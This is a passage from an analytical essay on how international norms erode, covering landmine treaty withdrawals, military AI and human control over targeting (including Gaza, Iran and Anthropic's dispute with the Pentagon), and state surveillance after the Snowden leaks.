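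Simmons and Jo's comparison of supporters to an investment portfolio fits the case better. The five members that left are only about 3 percent of the total, but they faced the same threat and withdrew almost together. Members in Africa and Latin America do not face that threat and have stayed. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed and its government publicly regretted Finland's decision, so geography made withdrawal likely but not inevitable.

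Ukraine's position is more awkward because a member that withdraws from the treaty during a war stays bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and several members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. The withdrawal rule is meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to use mines, but a country that believes its survival is at stake may ignore it, so that what would otherwise be a lawful exit becomes a violation.

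### Breaking a rule in secret and leaving it openly

Secrecy limits what a violator can do. The CIA needed foreign governments to host its prisons, and they agreed only as long as the prisons stayed secret. After the press exposed the prisons in 2005, several hosts ordered them closed, and the agency struggled to find replacements. By contrast, a country that has left the landmine treaty can openly order mines from a factory, train soldiers to lay them and mark the minefields on its maps.

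On the other hand, a secret violator is still bound by the rule, so a court can hold it liable years later. Poland had to compensate two of the CIA's prisoners because it had never left the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that properly leaves a treaty is not liable under it for what it does afterwards.

The decision rule can include the option of leaving. In the first section's example, the actor complied and lost 10 because it expected to lose 11.5 from a violation. Suppose it could also leave openly and lose only 6, in reputation. It would then leave, and doubling the penalty for violations would not change that, because it does not plan to commit any. Stricter enforcement can thus lead actors that would have cheated to leave instead, unless they would also lose a lot by leaving.

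When a government openly abandons a norm, the remaining supporters know who is still bound and can go on trusting them. A suspected breach does more damage to that trust. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the landmine treaty, of laying new mines along their border. Cambodia denied it, and other members had to wonder whether a fellow member was lying. But an open exit can spread sooner, since governments that were waiting for someone to go first can follow immediately, while a hidden breach can prompt others only after it is discovered.

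A state that wants to leave a treaty may have to give six months' notice and win a vote in parliament, but an AI developer can drop a voluntary promise by publishing a new version of its policy. If the change does little harm to its reputation, the developer will seldom have reason to break the promise in secret.

### Whether military doctrine explains more

In a 1997 article on the Second World War, Jeffrey Legro tested whether armies keep the rules that suit the way they already like to fight. He compared the norms limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of poison gas. He judged the strength of each norm by how precise it was, how long it had lasted, and how widely states accepted it.

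The rules for submarines were the most precise. A protocol of 1936, which Britain and Germany both accepted, required a submarine to bring passengers and crew to safety before sinking a merchant ship. Bombing had no comparable treaty. But the strength of a norm did not determine restraint. Germany abandoned the submarine rules step by step within about a year, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, the European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, though all the main powers had it.

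Legro found that each service's culture, meaning its shared beliefs about how to win wars, predicted its conduct better. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade. The British navy planned around battleships, gave submarines a minor role and was slower to turn them on merchant ships. Britain's air force believed that bombing cities could win a war. Most armies expected gas to slow their own advance, so they trained little to use it and had few plans that relied on it.

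Legro's comparison seriously challenges any claim that norms restrain armies by themselves, because it shows that a precise treaty could not overcome a doctrine that depended on breaking it. But the comparison cannot show where the doctrine came from, and norms can influence doctrine. Officers who expect a weapon to remain banned have less reason to train with it or build careers around it, and the stigma that Price describes may help explain why so few armies took up gas.

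The later cases support both points. Finland's defence plans had long relied on mines, and it joined the landmine treaty only in 2012, about 13 years after the treaty came into force. Its early departure is therefore not surprising. But Finland's doctrine was much the same before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so doctrine doesn't explain the timing.

The norm against torture had become part of military training. Senior American military lawyers objected in early 2003 to the interrogation methods that civilian officials wanted. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse. According to Schmidt and Sikkink, his first administration did not do so largely because the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment opposed it. A norm on military AI may likewise depend more on whether officers learn to follow it than on the agreements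 diplomats sign.

### Warning signs

Erosion of a norm should show in what violators say, how others react, and what institutions train and pay for. Each sign can mislead. Trump openly advocated torture instead of denying it, but the practice did not return during his first term. By 2004 many European officials had given up raising torture with American officials in formal meetings. They were frustrated, though their silence could have been mistaken for acceptance, and they protested more forcefully once the scandal broke over Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. Budgets and training can mislead because they change slowly, but they are harder to fake, since a ministry seldom pays for equipment and courses it does not expect to use.

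| Sign | Torture | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do violators still deny it? | Usually, though some politicians defend it | Yes | The states that left claim a right to use mines |
| Do others still object? | Yes, most strongly in Europe | Yes, but rarely with force | Yes, mostly in words |
| Do institutions still invest in compliance? | Yes, and monitoring spread after 2001 | Yes, and declared stockpiles are gone | At least three of the states that left plan to make mines |

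An invented example shows how much the signs might raise the chance that a norm collapses. Suppose one in ten disputed norms collapses, and each sign is three times as common among norms that collapse as among those that survive. A norm with one sign then has a 25 percent chance of collapse. If the signs were independent, a norm with all three would have a 75 percent chance. The true figure would be lower because the signs are not independent in practice. Other states have less to expose once a violator admits what it does, and a ministry that hears no objections finds it easier to cut the training.

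For a norm about AI, the third sign may be the hardest for outsiders to see. A company could still promise on its website to test its models while moving the people who run the tests to other work.

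## Military AI: the norm of human control over force

Nearly all governments in talks on military AI agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what that requires a person to do. Armies that already fight with AI have largely decided this for themselves.

### What counts as human control

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Armies also use AI to recommend targets, with a person approving each strike. In both cases, people disagree about how much the human has to contribute.

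The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners generally mean that somebody knows enough to judge a particular attack, has time to think about it and can stop it. A US defence department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls more loosely for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not oblige anyone to approve each attack, so a ship's captain could authorize a gun to fire at any incoming missile for the next hour and make no further decision in that time.

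Governments have tried to bridge the gap in a group of experts that meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States have both accepted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. They add that most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025.

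Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think the laws of war already require human control over force, while the United States considers such control useful guidance on how to obey those laws. An officer who let a machine choose targets unsupervised might therefore be breaking the law in Austria's view but only disregarding guidance in the United States' view. Since nobody at the Geneva talks openly rejects human responsibility, most of these arguments are about how to apply the norm. They are hard to settle because the word "appropriate" leaves so much to the judgment of whoever is using the weapon.

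### How use can set the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that scholars who study campaigns and treaties miss another source of norms, military practice. As armies design, test and use weapons, and train people to operate them, they form a view of how much human involvement is normal, usually without public debate. That view can become the standard by which they and others judge later weapons.

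Bode's later work with Tom Watts on air defence illustrates the argument. Systems such as the American Patriot can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles faster than a person, so the operator often has only seconds to overrule the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing all three people aboard. Armies kept buying such systems. Over several decades they came to accept a few seconds of supervision as enough for this task, although no conference had decided that it was.

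Existing weapons also influence the negotiations. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover only systems that identify, select and attack targets, because they fear that a broader one would include guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues attribute such seemingly technical disagreements to states' interest in which of their weapons a future agreement would cover.

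One objection is that a common practice is not yet a norm. Operators may accept a few seconds of supervision because they have no choice, and still think it is too little. Armies used landmines and cluster munitions for decades before most states banned them, so long use does not make a weapon permanently acceptable. Bode and Huelss's argument is most convincing where the professed norm is vague. Laying landmines clearly violates a ban on them, however many armies do it, but if every army gives its operators ten seconds to supervise a weapon, ten seconds may start to look like appropriate judgment.

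### Government support and the summit in Spain

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States presented its own political declaration there. Governments that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody checks whether they do. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The first draft also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

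The summits produced their own documents, none of them legally binding. The figures for the first two come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

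The number of states endorsing the A Coruña declaration depends on the date of the count. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed when the summit ended on 5 February. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Support therefore fell by at least a quarter from its peak in Seoul, and for the first time neither of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed.

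Fewer signatures do not necessarily mean a weaker norm. A researcher who advised on the summit told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. If so, part of the fall in signatures is what Downs and colleagues would expect when a promise gets deeper. The promises were still not very deep. For example, governments promised to share information about their oversight of military AI "where consistent with national security", which would allow them to share nothing. Several delegates also blamed the fall on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly.

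In 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but in December 2025 it voted against the next one, which passed by 164 votes to 6. This change is harder to explain by the wording of one document, and Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington was probably one reason. Most governments still support the norm in words, but support has fallen mainly among the states whose weapons matter most. The Dutch defence minister told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because each would like limits but fears being the only one to observe them.

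### The 2026 Review Conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow more than ten years of talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. In October, France, Germany and Italy, all major arms producers, were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

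The usual figure for states that support binding rules on autonomous weapons is about 100. It comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Jurist, a legal news service, more carefully describes the 98 as states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

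Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the final night. He campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but it is unusually detailed. The supporters first gave up "protocol", which would have meant a new treaty, and accepted the vaguer "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

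The expert group now has until 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide only then whether it should be legally binding, and any member can block that decision. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

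Russia and the United States evidently thought the wording mattered, since a government that expected to ignore any text it signed would have little reason to argue until dawn over a verb. Their resistance suggests that they expect a binding rule to be a burden, either because courts and allies might cite it or because breaking it would make them look worse. Their resistance is weaker evidence that the present norm restrains them, because they could accept human responsibility in general and still refuse every specific limit.

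### Targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that takes over near the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software steers the drone into it even if the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that kept steering by hand to the end would need five times as many drones for the same number of hits. Few armies at war would accept that to comply with a norm that carries no penalties.

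A person still chooses the target, so these drones fit most definitions of human control. They resemble a shell that nobody can call back after firing, except that software that loses its target may lock on to something else. Activists told ABC News that armies had sometimes used drones able to strike independently, but not yet widely. This restraint may not be due to the norm, since commanders also have a selfish reason to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops.

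Israel's war in Gaza raised a different problem, because people approved the targets but may have had little to do with choosing them. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He reported that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

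If the officers' figures are right, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has not published records that would confirm or refute the figures.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was faster still. Maven, a targeting system built by the American software company Palantir, helped the US armed forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported that November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but people may have had longer to decide on each one, because many work in parallel and planners choose some targets months in advance.

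One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders did not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether anyone checked it against recent images, or who approved the strike.

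Outdated intelligence also causes such disasters without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the US government blamed old maps. So the error at Minab doesn't by itself show that a machine made the decision. AI could still have contributed by speeding up the process. If staff can properly check 100 targets a day and software gives them 1,000, most targets will get less scrutiny, even if the software is at least as accurate as the analysts it replaced.

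### Whether quick approval is compliance

An army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike and still have given up most human control. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. In one unit, reviewers spend half an hour on each target and reject 80 of the wrong ones. In another, they spend 20 seconds on each target and reject only ten of the wrong ones.

| | No review | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
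|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes with human approval | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong targets rejected | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong targets struck | 100 | 90 | 20 |

Both units would report full compliance, but the quick review prevents only ten wrong strikes out of 100. This is the second kind of decoupling that Ali and colleagues described in AI companies, in which people follow a policy that has little effect on the outcome.

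Whether such approval complies with the norm depends on which version of the norm the army accepted. If the army promised only that a human would make the final decision, a 20-second approval complies. If it promised meaningful control, a review that hardly ever changes anything is at best an evasion, like the French order that no longer mentioned the Roma. It becomes a violation when commanders know that the reviewers cannot judge the targets but tell the public that they do. The officers' account of Gaza, if accurate, describes an evasion and perhaps a violation. The public evidence on Iran is too thin to classify the strikes there.

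Armies could make the question easier to answer by recording how long each review took, what the reviewer could see and how often reviewers said no. Few have a motive to publish this information. Meyer and Rowan would predict that armies avoid collecting it, because the figures might show that the formal procedure does little.

The norm seems to influence what armies and their suppliers are willing to say. Israel denied that its software chose targets, and in the American case, defenders of Maven have also said that a human decides. Nobody involved has argued that a machine should make the decision alone. That gives critics a standard to use in an inquiry or a lawsuit, but it also gives armies a reason to keep a person in the chain of approval merely so they can say one is there.

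### Google's weapons pledge

Maven began in 2017 as a project that used software to find objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

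Google gave up the contract before it made the pledge. Its employees had already changed the company's conduct, and the pledge recorded that change. The employees had no legal authority, but skilled engineers were scarce and expensive to replace, so their disapproval mattered more to Google than bad press.

They did not stop the project, though. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and the system that grew out of it helped choose targets in Iran. A norm can therefore constrain one company without changing what an army does, if another company will supply the army instead.

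After 2018, Google interpreted its promise fairly narrowly. It ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, which left it free to sell general computing services to armed forces. It won a share of a cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021 and a share of one with the Pentagon in 2022. When employees protested against the Israeli contract in 2024, Google dismissed about 50 of them. By then, the threat that had worked in 2018 was much less effective.

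In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google revised the rule openly, so taking weapons work afterwards would not violate it. The removal is some evidence that the pledge had constrained Google, since a company has less reason to delete a pledge that doesn't restrict it. It also shows that such a pledge offers little protection once a company really wants the work.

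### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to be approved for classified government networks.

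The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over terms of use. According to the court record, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its rules for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the second day.

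The government's response was severe:

- On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. It was the first time the government had done so to an American company.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- President Trump banned the company's products throughout the federal government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

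Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked the two wider bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

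The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

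Anthropic gave up something it plainly wanted, which is better evidence that the norm constrains behaviour than any declaration signed in The Hague or A Coruña. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract. It has an incentive to give a high figure in a lawsuit, and it may not have expected so harsh a penalty when it refused. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it refused out of conviction or because giving in would have damaged its standing with employees and customers. Both motives would count in favour of complying with the norm under the decision rule from the first section.

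That rule assumes that an authority punishes violations, but the government then punished Anthropic for keeping to a limit. This raised the burden of compliance for every other supplier. A developer that privately shares Anthropic's limits now has a reason to leave them out of its contracts.

The limits were also narrower than the public argument suggested. They did not cover the surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough for them, so a better model could remove the objection. The limits also did not rule out AI that helps a person choose targets, and Maven reportedly ran Claude during the strikes on Iran. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. So a supplier can keep a promise about autonomous weapons without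 knowing whether the person approving a strike had time to judge it.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to letting a supplier enforce those bans. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of the military belonged to the government and "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. It would be more persuasive if the government accepted some other outside check on the same conduct, but American diplomats opposed a binding one in Geneva that November.

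## Surveillance: what happens when secret violations are exposed

In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". In June newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. One was a secret court order that required a telephone company to hand over its customers' call records every day.

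Most governments profess a norm against arbitrary surveillance, because they have ratified a UN covenant that forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. But people under surveillance seldom know about it, so they can't protest until somebody reveals it. How governments respond to a leak is therefore the best evidence of whether the norm constrains them at all.

### Whether leaks made hypocrisy too expensive

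That autumn, Farrell and Finnemore argued that the leaks mattered more for the proof they supplied than for what they revealed. Experts already assumed that the United States bugged European institutions and hacked Chinese computers. Allied leaders benefited from American power and preferred not to notice. In the article, which Farrell reprinted in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013), they predicted that leaders could no longer ignore this conduct once official documents were public. The United States would have to make its words and actions match more closely, either by admitting that it acted out of self-interest or, as they preferred, by behaving better.

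Exposure seemed to push Brazil into responding to US spying. Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage* describes how President Dilma Rousseff cancelled a state visit to Washington after leaked documents confirmed that the NSA had spied on her government. She wanted closer economic ties and had probably suspected the spying, but ignoring it in public would have hurt her chances of re-election.

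Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, an American think tank, replied that governments deal with the United States because they need it. Germany might be angry that the NSA had bugged Angela Merkel's phone, he wrote, but it would not leave NATO over it. In a comment on *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell, 2014), Farrell conceded that leaders wanted to return to business as usual, but he was betting that their voters would not let them. He expected the coming disputes between Europe and the United States over data privacy to be the test.

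Farrell and Finnemore's most specific claim, that the leaks had forced Washington to abandon its campaign to shame China over hacking, held up poorly. Seven months after they made it, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing commercial secrets. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement rested on a distinction between commercial theft and ordinary espionage, which Farrell and Finnemore had expected to be ignored.

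The quarrel with Brazil also faded, and Rousseff visited Washington in June 2015. But in December 2013 Brazil had chosen Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined the American bid. Cohen was broadly right about alliances, though he underestimated the temporary damage.

Farrell and Finnemore's prediction about technology was more accurate. They expected the engineers who set the internet's standards to adopt stronger encryption. In 2014 those engineers formally declared that pervasive monitoring was an attack on the internet. The share of web pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from under a third that year to about four-fifths in 2020. Snowden's disclosures explain only part of this increase, because companies also wanted encryption to stop criminals. But wider encryption made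 some kinds of interception harder whether or not governments changed their policies.

Brazil and Germany proposed a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2013. An early draft suggested that surveillance abroad could violate human rights. Before the vote-free adoption, the United States and its closest intelligence partners negotiated a weaker text, which expressed deep concern about the "negative impact" of such surveillance on those rights. The UN appointed a special investigator on privacy in 2015. The resolution made it harder to argue that privacy rights don't apply online, but it is difficult to find any surveillance programme that a government ended because of it.

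### American rules changed more than American collection

Collection fell most clearly for Americans' telephone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the NSA's bulk collection of these records was unlawful, and Congress ended it the next month. The NSA could still request the records of particular targets and their contacts, and it received more than 500 million records this way in 2017. It then found that companies had sent it some records it had no right to, deleted three years' worth of records, and stopped making these requests by 2019.

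The burden of complying (c in the first section's decision rule) was low because these records were easy to give up. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog, had reported in 2014 that it knew of no terrorism investigation in which the bulk programme had made a concrete difference.

Collection from foreigners was more valuable, and it grew. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general rules once a year, but not each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began to publish figures after Obama told the agencies to declassify as much as they could, according to its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2014), which estimated that there were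 89,138 targets in 2013. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) puts the number for 2025 at 349,823, nearly four times as many.

The number of targets does not measure how many messages the agencies collect, and it might have grown faster without the leaks. Some of the growth may reflect the spread of smartphones and cloud services. Still, there is little evidence that exposure shrank the programme, and Congress widened it in 2024 by adding drug trafficking to the subjects agencies may collect information about.

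American agencies also collect messages between their foreign targets and people in the United States, and the FBI can search these for Americans without a warrant. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI attributes the lower level largely to technical controls, stricter policies and the caution of individual staff after Congress tightened the rules in 2024. But the number rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025, which ODNI called a slight increase.

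The leaks probably contributed to that fall, but only indirectly and after a decade. They led to a 2015 law that required agencies to publish more figures, and the government also released court opinions describing improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests. Members of Congress could then cite figures when demanding a remedy. Although the FBI now searches the collected messages less often, the NSA has not collected fewer of them.

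Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the court had already approved another year of collection. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies would still have to hand over messages while that approval lasted. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Civil liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Like the limits in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, that requirement would not protect foreigners.

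Some European governments responded to the leaks by legalizing what their agencies already did. Britain passed a law in 2016 that openly authorized bulk interception and added judges to the approval process, and Germany passed one for its foreign intelligence service the same year. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system had lacked adequate safeguards, but it accepted that a state may intercept messages in bulk. Exposure led to rules for bulk interception and also gave it a firmer legal basis.

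### Courts that could stop the flow of data

In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority about Facebook. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000, the European Commission had declared that American companies protected it adequately if they joined the Safe Harbour arrangement. Schrems argued that the Snowden documents proved otherwise, and his cases ended Safe Harbour and later the arrangement that replaced it.

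| Arrangement | Commission's approval | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | The same court struck it down in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | A lower EU court upheld it in 2025, and an appeal is pending |

In the first judgment, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the CJEU held that general access by the authorities to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy. In the second, *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems* (2020), it found that American programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent body to complain to. Companies could still use another legal route, standard contracts between the sender and receiver of the data, but these now required more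 checks.

The European judges had no power over the NSA, but they could threaten a flow of data that American companies needed. Schrems said in 2020 that surveillance reform had become "crucial for the business interests of Silicon Valley" (EU Reporter). This is the best support for Farrell's bet on data privacy, although the pressure came more from a persistent litigant and a court than from the angry voters he had in mind.

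American procedure did change. In 2022 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to limit their surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear foreigners' complaints. But the transfers continued. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States after the 2020 judgment, and gave it about five months to stop. The Commission approved the new framework in July, before the deadline, so Meta never had to stop the transfers.

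Several of the safeguards have since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Lawfare pointed out that the board then had too few members to open investigations or issue reports. The board had been reviewing a report on the use of facial recognition at airports, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that May, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended the ruling that summer.

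In September 2025 the EU's General Court nevertheless dismissed a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. The National Law Review noted that the court seemed to judge American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved the framework, and so did not consider the later dismissals. Latombe appealed, and the CJEU's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States as a party to the case.

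Then in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies' promises under the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. It also said that the Data Protection Review Court is not a real court, because it sits inside the Justice Department and rests on an order that the president can change. noyb is a litigant with an interest in the framework's collapse, but the EU's own data protection board was worried enough to ask the European Commission for a review.

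EU and US officials said in November 2026 that the Data Privacy Framework was sound. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that it had more than 3,700 participants and that Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new challenge. Both governments have a strong reason to keep calling the protection adequate, because the alternative would disrupt trade, so the framework resembles the stable hypocrisy that Krasner described. It is less stable, however, because judges whom neither government controls have twice refused to accept that the protection was adequate.

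### UNESCO's clause and the spread of facial recognition

In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says nobody should use AI systems for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour. China and Russia endorsed it. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation is not binding and does not define mass surveillance.

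Governments kept buying AI surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. His 2022 update found 97 of 179, and 78 of those used facial recognition in public places. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. His count also includes lawful police work as well as abuse, so it doesn't measure how many governments broke their promise.

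China is the easier case because hardly any definition of mass surveillance would exclude its policing of Xinjiang, where the state has detained vast numbers of Uyghurs. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app used there and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. Chinese rules that took effect in June 2025 require companies to offer an alternative to facial recognition in many situations, but they do little to restrain the police.

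Britain is harder to classify because the police and their opponents both accept that mass surveillance is wrong but disagree about whether live facial recognition is an example of it. The Guardian reported that police there scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to fifty. London's police call the method targeted because the software compares each face with a list of wanted people and deletes it at once if there is no match. Opponents reply that it checks everyone who walks past. In the year to September 2025 the London force scanned about 3.15 million faces and made 962 arrests, roughly one for every 3,300 faces.

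UNESCO's clause has not helped either side much. No court applies it, and no company loses access to a market when a government ignores it. The European privacy rules that Schrems used also contained general words such as "adequate" and "necessary", but judges had the authority to decide what those words meant.

### Europe's ban and Hungary's cameras

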